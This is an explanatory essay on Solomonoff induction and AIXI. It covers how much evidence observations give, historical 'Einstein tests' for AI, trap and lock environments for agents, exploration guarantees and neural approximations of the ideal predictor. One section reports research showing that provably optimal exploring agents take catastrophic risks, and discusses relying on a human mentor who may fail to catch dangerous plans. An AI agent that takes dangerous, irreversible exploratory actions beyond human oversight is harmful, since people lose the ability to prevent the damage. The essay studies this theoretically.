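A frame gives more information after a longer fall. After one metre the shift is a billionth of a metre, and a frame taken at that moment provides 1.8 × 10^(−11) bits. Raising the odds of relativity against Newton's law a thousandfold takes 10 bits, so the predictor would need about 550 billion such frames. At one drop per second, this would take 17,000 years. If relativity started 100 bits behind, it would take ten times as long to become as probable as Newton's law.

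Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the predictor knows exactly how fast the apple would fall under Newton's law. The predictor would have to learn the strength of gravity from the same drops, and a slightly heavier Earth under Newton's law would produce the same fall as relativity. No number of drops from one height could then distinguish the two explanations. Air resistance is also a problem, because by the end of a one-metre fall it amounts to 1 or 2 percent of the apple's weight, more than ten million times the effect of relativity.

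Physicists have therefore relied on instruments and objects for which the predictions differ more. titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the attraction between metal balls. No one would record this attraction by accident. Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a rod that twisted very easily and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

### The evidence available in 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a test that starts from much better data. Researchers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity by itself. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed the test at an AI congress in New Delhi and expects a system to pass it within the next decade.

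Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) put forward a similar idea a year earlier in *The Einstein Test*. In a later, more general version, also titled *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a past breakthrough without telling the system which one. The system would then receive a dataset of everything known before that breakthrough.

By 1911, astronomers had recorded strong evidence against Newton's law. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and after allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers found 43 arcseconds of motion per century that Newton's law did not explain (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that this discrepancy had been known for decades, and that Einstein's theory gives the right number without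 being adjusted to fit.

If we assume astronomers had measured the effect to within 2 arcseconds, the same formula shows how much more we learn from Mercury than from the apple.

| Observation | Difference between the theories | Typical error | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, third frame | 2.2 × 10^(−11) m | 0.2 mm | under 10^(−14) bits |
| Apple, after falling one metre | 10^(−9) m | 0.2 mm | 1.8 × 10^(−11) bits |
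| Mercury, over a century | 43 arcseconds | 2 arcseconds | about 330 bits |

The comparison uses Newton's law in its original form, but astronomers had proposed ways to repair it. One was an undiscovered planet near the Sun, called Vulcan. Describing Vulcan takes six numbers for its orbit and one for its mass, which adds about 70 bits at 10 bits per number. Vulcan should also have been visible during eclipses, but repeated searches had found nothing.

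In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested a simpler change to Newton's law. If gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury moves as observed. Writing down that number might take 20 bits, so if relativity were more than 20 bits longer than Newton's law, Hall's law would get more weight than relativity given only the data on Mercury. But under Hall's law, every orbit turns by the same additional angle per revolution. The Moon goes around the Earth about 1,337 times in a century, so its orbit would turn by an additional 139 arcseconds in that time. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out.

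With the full astronomical tables of 1911, M might therefore have ranked general relativity first, provided the theory's program is at most a few hundred bits longer than those of its rivals. The record also included special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and his 1907 remark that a person in free fall feels no gravity. A model given all of this would start with much of what Einstein used to develop general relativity.

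For most physicists, the decisive test of general relativity came in 1919, when astronomers observing an eclipse confirmed its prediction that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate. Science 2.0 holds that such a prediction carries a different weight from an explanation of something already known. M treats the two alike, because it fixes every theory's prior weight before any data arrive. People have reason to be more careful, since they can adjust a theory to fit results they already know. In M's mixture, an adjustment such as Hall's exponent makes the program longer and so lowers its prior weight.

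### Did Einstein need the data?

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Einstein started from abstract principles, looked for a theory that satisfied them, and only then turned to observations. He did not derive general relativity from observations of Mercury. The paper counts general relativity among the discoveries that introduced a new mathematical framework, and finds no AI system that has yet made such a discovery in physics.

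In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that large language models cannot take such a step. Zahavy accepts that they could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks they could not have found the assumptions, because there were too few observations for a method that generalises from data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* (2026) adds the example of Vulcan. On Zahavy's argument, a system that only tries to reduce its prediction errors would have invented another planet, as the astronomers did.

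Zahavy's argument is about how a system with limited computation could search, so it does not apply to M. Few observations disagreed with Newton's law, but under the assumption above, Mercury alone provided about 330 bits. M also needs no leap of imagination to reach a new theory, because its mixture already contains every computable theory. For people and real AI systems, the difficulty is finding one good program of several thousand bits among an astronomical number of bad ones, and unlimited computation would remove this difficulty.

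The equivalence of gravity and acceleration is no help to a predictor that sees only the apple, because it makes an accelerating spaceship one more explanation the predictor can't rule out. Einstein could use the equivalence because he knew a great deal of other physics. He made it a principle that his new theory had to satisfy: no local experiment can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

### Models trained only on old texts

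A current language model can't take the 1911 test, because it has read about relativity. In one experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much such knowledge matters by asking a model with 20 billion parameters which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the known facts. The model was right in 87 percent of trials when the text used the usual names, but in only 48 percent when it used neutral ones (guessing would give 50 percent). The exception was the choice between Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, which the model always got right because it recognised a well-known formula even with its symbols renamed.

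Several groups have therefore trained models on old texts alone. Philip Ball described these efforts in *Nature* in 2026, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises the results for a Chinese newspaper. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

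The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, imitating the style of old physics books without connecting the facts. The lift also gave it one of Einstein's central ideas, so even a success would not have been a discovery from observations alone.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the project's standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and that the model it describes starts from a separate, stricter one. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a larger model trained on texts from before 1931 and cite Hassabis's question as a motive for such work. But general relativity was 15 years old by then, so this model could only be tested on later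 discoveries. Despite its cutoff, the model also correctly names the American president of 1936, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913*.

Luo and colleagues trained a model, TypewriterLM, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and notes by later editors, but warn that it is hard to eliminate every leak of later text. They also compared several such models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

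| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Score on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Models that do so poorly at school science were unlikely to find general relativity, and their failure does not suggest that the record of 1911 contained too little evidence. Their training texts are also far from complete. Scientific papers make up 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, which is in English, whereas Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time wrote in German.

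A simpler experiment avoids these problems by using an artificial world. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. M could not keep using separate laws for long, because if a law takes 100 bits, separate laws for 1,000 systems take 100,000 bits, while a single law that fits all of them takes 100.

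Shalyt and colleagues recommend both tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws and historical tests like the one for 1911. They argue that if AI systems pass these tests but still find no comparable new theory of the real world, the obstacle may lie in physics itself, because the remaining laws may be too complex or no feasible experiment may be able to test them. Quantum gravity could be such a case. Science 2.0 notes that physicists already have several detailed candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental result that favours one over the others.

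## A lock and a one-way door: when the predictor has to act

In all the cases so far, the predictor's forecasts did not affect the sequence. An agent such as AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what it observes and what reward it receives. Solomonoff's bound of K(μ) ln 2 on a passive predictor's total error does not apply to the reward such an agent misses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows this with two examples, which we can picture as a lock and a one-way door.

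### A lock that only opens or stays shut

Someone sets a lock to a random 20-bit code. The agent enters a code, and the lock either opens, which brings a reward, or stays shut. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 codes. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the right code could come last, after 1,048,575 wrong tries. At one try per second, this takes about 12 days. If the agent tries the codes in random order, the expected number of wrong tries is about 524,000.

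Now suppose the agent enters one bit at a time, and a light shows whether each bit is right. This is ordinary sequence prediction, and the agent makes at most 20 mistakes.

A passive predictor makes at most K(μ) errors in a deterministic environment, but Hutter shows that every agent makes on the order of 2^K(μ) errors in some environments. For a 100-bit secret, K(μ) is 100 and 2^K(μ) is about 10^30. A limit of 2^K(μ) errors is of little use, because no agent will run for that many steps.

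The numbers differ so much because a wrong try reveals so little. When M guesses a bit wrong, the actual bit eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. A wrong code eliminates only itself and gives just 0.0000014 bits of evidence, because the agent already expected the lock to stay shut with probability 0.999999. The agent's forecasts are so accurate that their total log loss is only one bit after 524,288 failed tries, and 20 bits in the worst case. The limit on prediction error still holds, but accurately predicting that the lock will stay shut doesn't help the agent open it.

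More computation would not help either. With the encrypted stream, a predictor could test every possible key against the symbols it had already seen, but the agent at the lock can test codes only by trying them on the lock, one at a time. An agent with a halting oracle therefore needs as many tries as any other.

Information from elsewhere does help. If the agent has already seen a note with 15 of the 20 bits, only 32 codes remain, and it makes at most 31 wrong tries. Hutter makes the general point that once the past x contains most of the description of μ, a limit of the form 2^K(μ | x) can be small even though 2^K(μ) is enormous.

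### A list of possible environments

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has a list of N possible environments, one of which is the true one. They counted the steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best it could still achieve. Their algorithm, MERL, keeps this number, with high probability, below

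N / (ε² (1 − γ)³),

apart from a constant and logarithmic factors. Each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, so the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

At each step, MERL looks for the plan for which two of the remaining environments give the most different forecasts of future reward. If those forecasts differ by more than a small margin, it follows the plan for a while and compares the actual reward with both. It removes an environment from the list once the total error of that environment's forecasts gets too large. If no two environments' forecasts differ by more than the margin, it doesn't matter much which environment is true, so MERL acts as if the first one on the list is true.

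Doubling the length of the list adds only ln 2 to the limit on a passive predictor's total error, but with the lock it roughly doubles the number of bad steps. Lattimore and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their example is a noisy version of the lock in which one of N actions is slightly better than the rest.

Many environments are easier than this. If there is a fixed number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action, one observation rules out many environments at once. The number of bad steps then grows at most with the square of the number of states, whereas the general limit would grow exponentially. No single finite limit covers all computable environments.

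### When acting saves observations

An agent that can choose its own tests may also learn much faster than a passive observer. Suppose a furnace has 1,048,576 heat settings, and a sample melts at every setting at or above some unknown one. An agent can find that setting in 20 tests by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. An observer who sees the results of randomly chosen settings must wait until both the lowest setting that melts the sample and the one just below it have come up, which takes about 1.57 million observations on average.

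| Task with 1,048,576 possibilities | Expected information from the first test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lock, "open" or "shut" | 0.00002 bits | up to 1,048,575 |
| Lock, feedback on each bit | 1 bit | 20 |
| Furnace, the agent chooses the settings | 1 bit | 20 |
| Furnace, random settings | 0.72 bits | about 1.57 million on average |

The first random setting is nearly as informative as a chosen one. But once the observer has narrowed the range to 1 percent, 99 of 100 random settings fall outside it and give no new information. The agent's advantage is smaller when a rough answer is enough. To find the melting point to within 1 percent of the range, the agent needs 7 tests and the observer about 200.

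Finding the most informative test takes only computation, so an agent with unlimited computing power can always do it. This doesn't help with the lock, where every test is equally uninformative at the start.

Sometimes observation alone can't distinguish two explanations, however much data the predictor has. If a lamp is always on when a switch is up, the switch may control the lamp, or a timer may control both. Both explanations predict the same observations, but an agent can tell them apart at once by flipping the switch. Cavendish's experiment with metal balls was an intervention of this kind.

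### A door that closes behind the agent

In Hutter's other example, the agent's first action is to choose between two doors. Behind one, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it receives 0. It can never come back, and nothing it has seen indicates which door is which.

This world has two versions, one with the good door on the left and one with it on the right. An agent that always goes left receives a million rewards in a million steps in the first version and none in the second. An agent that tosses a coin expects half a million in each. No agent can expect more than half a million in both versions, because its chances of going left and going right add up to 1.

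Both versions have very short programs. The loss grows with the number of steps while K(μ) stays the same, so no function of K(μ) can bound it, not even 2^K(μ). In passive prediction, a wrong guess adds one error and the next symbol arrives regardless, but here the first mistake determines all later rewards.

AIXI would choose the door whose good version has the greater weight, and the universal machine determines which door that is. A halting oracle would let AIXI compare the weights more exactly, but the weights contain no information about the doors.

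Hutter considered it unfair to blame an agent for everything that follows from one uninformed choice, so he proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. At every step, we compare the agent's action with the best one available from its current position. Going through the wrong door then counts as one error. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's share of wrong decisions goes to zero in every environment that matters.

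Behind the bad door every action is equally good, so by this way of counting the agent acts optimally from then on. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some artificial environments, an agent can best limit its number of bad steps by jumping straight into such a trap. They regard this as a flaw in the criterion.

### What AIXI learns along its path

AIXI's forecasts still converge to the true probabilities for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* adds that AIXI's expectation of its own future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. Neither result covers actions AIXI doesn't take.

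*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how a Bayesian agent can miss a better option. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing before some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that the second action never pays, and spreads the other half over i = 0, 1, 2, ... with weights 1/4, 1/12, 1/24, .... It discounts rewards by 10 percent per step.

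We scale values so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1. The safe action is then worth 0.5. Trying the second action is worth 1 if it succeeds and at most 0.45 if it never yields a reward, because the agent gives up one reward from the safe action. So a try is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1/11. At step 0 the chance is 1/4, and the agent should explore early on. After a failed try at step t, the chance that the second action will ever yield a reward is 1/(t + 3). If a try fails at step 9 or later, this chance is below 1/11, and the agent never tries again.

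Suppose the second action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000. The agent stopped trying that action long before, so from then on it receives half the reward it could. Yet it makes no more prediction errors, because at every step it expects 1/2 and receives 1/2. Nothing it sees contradicts its belief that the second action probably gives no reward.

Given its starting weights, stopping is the agent's best available decision, so the agent has not miscalculated. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting, which requires the agent to start collecting rewards before it has had time to explore enough.

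### Acting well in the long run

Acting well eventually is a weaker goal than earning nearly as much as possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes, but in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

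In 2010, Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fail to be optimal, and extended the result to every Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, this refuted Hutter's conjecture, even for weak optimality. The proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any other agent could do better across all deterministic computable environments. They found that no agent is strongly optimal if a program can compute how the agent discounts future rewards. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. After some point, a strongly optimal agent must never choose "down" for a long stretch. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every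 further "down". The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it never unlocks the reward.

Whether an agent can be weakly optimal depends partly on how far ahead it looks. If each reward counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, an agent can be weakly optimal by exploring at random times, in random bursts that get longer. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent looks further ahead over time, and no agent is even weakly optimal. A deterministic agent that a computer could run also can't be weakly optimal, because another program can predict its actions and reward only the ones it doesn't take.

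*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which treats an agent as a fixed function from its history to its next action. Such an agent has a last long stretch of choosing "down". Inq explores at random, with a probability that goes to zero, but it never stops exploring for good. The reward it expects to lose by exploring therefore goes to zero, and it eventually finds every hidden reward of this kind.

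### A prior that prevents exploration

How much AIXI explores depends on its universal machine. Changing the machine changes the limit on prediction errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI.

For any computable way of behaving, such as "always press the left button", Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that acts exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent behaves that way. If the agent ever presses another button, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They give ν a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, which again yields a universal mixture. With this "dogmatic" prior, AIXI keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects that to bring an average reward above ε.

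If ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99 percent of the total weight while the agent presses the left button, because ν and the ordinary mixture make the same forecasts and no observation changes their relative weights. Any other button gives no reward under ν and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is below 0.01. If the left button gives 0.02, the agent will press it forever, even if the button next to it would give 1.

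The new mixture gives every record at least 1/200 of the probability that the ordinary mixture does. If it were used for prediction, its loss on any sequence would therefore exceed the ordinary mixture's by less than 8 bits. An agent that uses it, however, can lose 98 percent of all possible reward because of the same small bias.

The prior can also make AIXI bad at prediction. Suppose the agent receives a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, and the prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow this policy and do worse than coin tossing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

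Leike and Hutter construct another machine for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The first m bits of every program scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Averaged over these random bits, what the agent sees doesn't depend on what it does, so every way of behaving looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also describes a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, from taking any action.

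These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal on average, because an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when environments are weighted using another. Pareto optimality is an even weaker guarantee here than it was for prediction, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that does nothing. Whenever another policy acts differently, some environment gives full reward for the original policy's choice and none for the other's.

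Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behaviour depends on the choice of machine. The machines in their proofs are artificial, and nobody has shown that an ordinary programming language would lead to such extreme behaviour. But Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior, so choosing a more natural language can't guarantee enough exploration either.

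### Making the agent explore

One repair is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

- Thompson sampling picks one environment at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.
- BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls over time.
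- Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

The first two are weakly optimal in all computable environments, given suitable discounting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a framework for several learning agents, still describes AIXI's failure under bad priors as a problem and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy.

But an agent that must find every hidden reward also has to try dangerous things. Cohen and colleagues prove that if no course of action in the true environment leads to almost maximal reward forever, then for any event one can define, including the agent's own destruction, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities. A slightly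 weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents.

The proof resembles the argument about "up" and "down". Suppose an agent has jumped off a roof ten times and decides never to jump again. In some computable environment that matches everything it has seen, the eleventh jump leads to maximal reward forever. To be optimal in every computable environment, the agent therefore has to jump again, and the same applies after every further jump. If each jump has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1 percent.

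Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point stop exploring, because some things are too dangerous to try. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and never tested it. Leike and Hutter had raised a similar objection to BayesExp, which has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful. If the world contains traps, asymptotic optimality seems to be the wrong goal.

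### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee has one set of weights for possible environments and another for the mentor's possible ways of acting. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When it acts itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

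They prove that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee looks a bounded number of steps ahead and that the ways of acting it considers possible for the mentor include the mentor's actual one. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

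The guarantee is much weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never tries the better of two actions, Mentee may never discover it. The mentor also has to avoid the traps. Letting a mentor veto risky actions would interfere less with a capable agent, but the mentor would have to recognise the danger in time, which may be difficult when the agent's plans are complex and unfamiliar.

A mentor helps by supplying information. A mentor who knows the code to the lock can give the agent all 20 bits in a single demonstration, and one who knows which door is good can save it from having to guess. A mentor who knows neither is no better off than the agent.

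Cohen and colleagues also report a stronger result by Kosoy for environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, an agent that copies only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state has finite regret, meaning a finite total loss compared with the best policy. The result does not carry over to general environments, where the same situation may never occur twice.

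### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of learning agents avoids traps by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Hutter that a Bayesian agent is strongly optimal in this setting if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time. The reward it loses while exploring is then small compared with the future reward that exploring can gain.

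But assuming that every mistake can be undone rules out what makes exploration dangerous. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that errors in data follow a normal distribution, which often makes a method only slightly worse when it is somewhat wrong. If a mistake can't be undone, a method that assumes it can may fail catastrophically.

The assumption also solves only the problem of the door. No mistake at the lock is permanent, because the agent can always enter another code, but it could still need up to a million tries. With a 40-bit code and one try per second, finding the code could take almost 35,000 years.

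## A neural network trained to imitate the ideal predictor

Solomonoff's guarantee applies to the exact mixture M, which no computer can evaluate. Researchers can train an ordinary neural network to approximate M. The network forecasts quickly but gets some probabilities slightly wrong. These errors matter little on average, but they can make the guarantee fail in a particular environment.

### Why training produces a mixture

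To make each training sequence, we pick one of many sources ν with probability w(ν) and let it generate symbols. The network predicts each symbol, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower its log loss. The network doesn't receive the name of the source, so it has to infer what is likely to come next from the earlier symbols.

Suppose the training set has 3,200 sequences in the proportions of the earlier toy mixture: 1,600 are all ones, 800 alternate starting with 1, and 800 come from a fair coin. The 800 alternating sequences begin with 10, and so do about 200 of the coin's. Of these 1,000 sequences, about 900 continue with a 1. The forecast with the lowest log loss after 10 is therefore 0.9, the same number Bayes' rule gave.

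*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states that, in general, a network's average log loss on the training mix is the entropy of ξ, the weighted average of the sources, plus the relative entropy between ξ and the network's probabilities. The network can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if the network predicts exactly as ξ does. The second term, written η, is the network's excess log loss over the whole sequence, not per symbol.

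A network that matches ξ adapts to each new sequence even though its parameters stay fixed after training, because its forecasts depend on the earlier symbols in the way Bayes' rule requires. If ξ gives each distribution ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), it is the Solomonoff mixture.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on the programs' length and running time, and trained several types of neural network on the output. These included LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and Transformers, the type behind today's language models, which can look back at all the symbols in their input. In theory, the procedure converges to Solomonoff induction as the limits are relaxed.

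Larger networks predicted better, and large Transformers trained on random programs also did well on other tasks. Large LSTMs and Transformers performed optimally on sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. *Learning Universal Predictors* takes this as evidence that such networks can represent Bayesian mixtures.

The Transformers often did best on sequences no longer than those in training, but on longer ones they were often the worst of all the networks. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), by Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock, suggests this happened because these Transformers labelled each position in a fixed way and were never trained on labels above 256. A scheme based on the distance between symbols might have avoided the problem.

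Even with better labels, training on sequences of 256 symbols controls the error on only 256 symbols, whereas Solomonoff's theorem covers an infinite sequence. Li and Teng list extending this to longer sequences as an open problem.

### One source in a billion

If M predicts a source μ of complexity K(μ), its total expected error is at most K(μ) ln 2. Li and Teng prove that a network with excess log loss η still has a finite total error on every source in the mix. If w is the source's weight, the limit is

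1.10 × ( log₂(1/w) + η/w ).

With Solomonoff's weights, this is of order K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ).

The second term arises because η is an average over the training mix. A source with weight w contributes only a fraction w of the training sequences, so if the whole excess loss falls on those sequences, their average excess loss is η/w. It can be even larger if the network beats the mixture on other sequences, because those gains lower the overall average. Li and Teng show that allowing for this raises the limit by only a constant factor.

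The table compares the two terms for an excess log loss of 0.001 bits, taking w as exactly 2^(−K(μ)).

| K(μ) | Limit for the exact mixture | Penalty term η × 2^K(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 1 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | 1,049 |
| 30 bits | 20.8 | 1.07 million |
| 40 bits | 27.7 | 1.1 billion |

Each additional bit of complexity in the source doubles the penalty. For a 30-bit source, keeping the penalty as low as 30 would require the network's excess loss over the whole sequence to be below 0.00000003 bits.

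Li and Teng construct an example in which an error of this size occurs. The source is deterministic, and its sequence begins with a string y, to which the mixture gives probability q. The predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after y, where it gives even odds for the next N symbols, as long as they match the source's sequence.

Only a fraction q of the training sequences begin with y. An even forecast adds at most one bit of expected log loss, so the N bad forecasts raise the average loss by at most q × N bits. But the source's sequence always begins with y, so the predictor makes all N bad forecasts on it, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error.

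With q = 2^(−30) and η = 0.001, N can be 1,073,741. The predictor's total error on this source is then at least 537,000. If it breaks ties with a coin toss, it predicts the wrong bit about 537,000 times, while the exact mixture makes at most 30 mistakes. Only about one training sequence in a billion begins with y, so these errors barely increase the training loss.

The construction needs a source with an opening string whose probability under the mixture is about equal to the source's weight, and Li and Teng find infinitely many. Each prints m ones, a zero, m bits with no short description, and then zeros forever. The number of ones gives the length of the m-bit block, so the opening string itself determines where it ends. A standard coding theorem therefore limits the mixture's probability for that string to about 2^(−K(μ)). This makes the penalty term tight up to a constant factor, however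 small η is.

### The average hides the failure

The approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the total squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their training weights. For η = 0.001, this bound is about 0.0007.

The two results are consistent because the source in the example has a weight of only 2^(−30), so its error of 537,000 adds just 0.0005 to the weighted average. A second source of the same weight with an equally large error would take the average above the limit, so no network with so small an η can fail this badly on many sources of that weight. The worst case is a network built to fail on one particular source, and the average does not show which one.

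The proof uses the fact that the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the sources' forecasts. For any set of numbers, the average squared distance to a given number equals the average squared distance to their mean plus the squared distance from the mean to the given number. The network's extra error is therefore exactly the squared difference between its forecasts and the mixture's, averaged over the training mix. Averaging the worst-case limits instead would give infinity for an infinite list of sources.

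The mixture is also the best predictor on average under relative entropy, but not under the measure Hutter and Muchnik used, which is based on square roots of probabilities. Suppose a sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros otherwise. The mixture gives a probability of 0.75 that the first bit is 1, but the best forecast under Hutter and Muchnik's measure is 0.9.

Li and Teng suggest that the contrast helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, and still do poorly in rare situations. The theorem shows that both can happen together, but not that real failures have this cause. A language model's excess log loss on a long text is surely far above 0.001 bits.

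### When the test differs from the training

Users rarely meet sources in the same proportions as the training mix. Li and Teng therefore consider new weights, none of which is more than C times the training weight. The average error is at most that of the ideal mixture for the new weights, plus

ln 2 × ( √(log₂ C) + √(C × η) )².

This is of order log C + C × η. Setting C = 1 gives the average-case result. If the test uses only one source, C is 1/w, which gives the worst-case result up to a constant.

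If a family of sources makes up 1 percent of the training mix and all of the test data, C is 100. The limits for η = 0.001 are as follows.

| Family's share of training | Limit on the additional error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 5.8 |
| one in a million | 900 |
| one in a billion | 700,000 |

At 1 percent, most of the limit comes from log C, which reflects the error made while recognising that a sequence belongs to this family. The exact training mixture can make this error too. At one in a billion, nearly all of the limit comes from the approximation.

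Developers can protect an important but rare family by giving it a larger share of the training data. Raising the share from one in a million to 10 percent lowers the limit from 900 to 2.6, if the network reaches the same η on the new mix. The same reasoning supports mixing old data into later training on a new task, so that neither the old tasks nor the new one has a tiny share.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for a network than for the exact mixture. If switching machines changes program lengths by up to c bits, the exact mixture's error limit changes by about c. For a network, Li and Teng's bound multiplies η by 4^c as well. This factor is about a million for c = 10 and about 10^180 for interpreters of 300 bits.

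### Learning from a finite training set

So far η has measured the loss on the full training mix, but a real network learns from a limited number of sequences. Li and Teng prove that, with high probability, the network's excess log loss is close to the sum of the error from the limits of its design and the error from imperfect optimisation. The probability of a larger excess falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

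The expected excess log loss can still be infinite. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and the only models available in training are "always 0" and a coin that shows 1 a quarter of the time. If all m training tosses are 0, which has probability 2^(−m), training selects "always 0", and this model has infinite log loss as soon as a 1 appears. The expected squared error stays finite because each step adds at most 2, and the part due to limited sampling also falls exponentially as m grows.

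The exponential rate in the proof is proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 100-bit string is possible, the rarest has probability at most 2^(−100), so the proof guarantees little until there are on the order of 2^200 training sequences. Training may work with far fewer sequences in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

Li and Teng also consider two ways to reduce the worst-case penalty. One is to minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average, which requires category labels during training but not afterwards. The other is to minimise the average of the squared log loss, or of a higher power, which gives more weight to rare large losses. With the square, the penalty is of order √(η/w), plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. If η/w is about a million, its square root is about a thousand,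 but η now measures the excess in squared log loss and may be harder to keep small.

### Do language models approximate the mixture?

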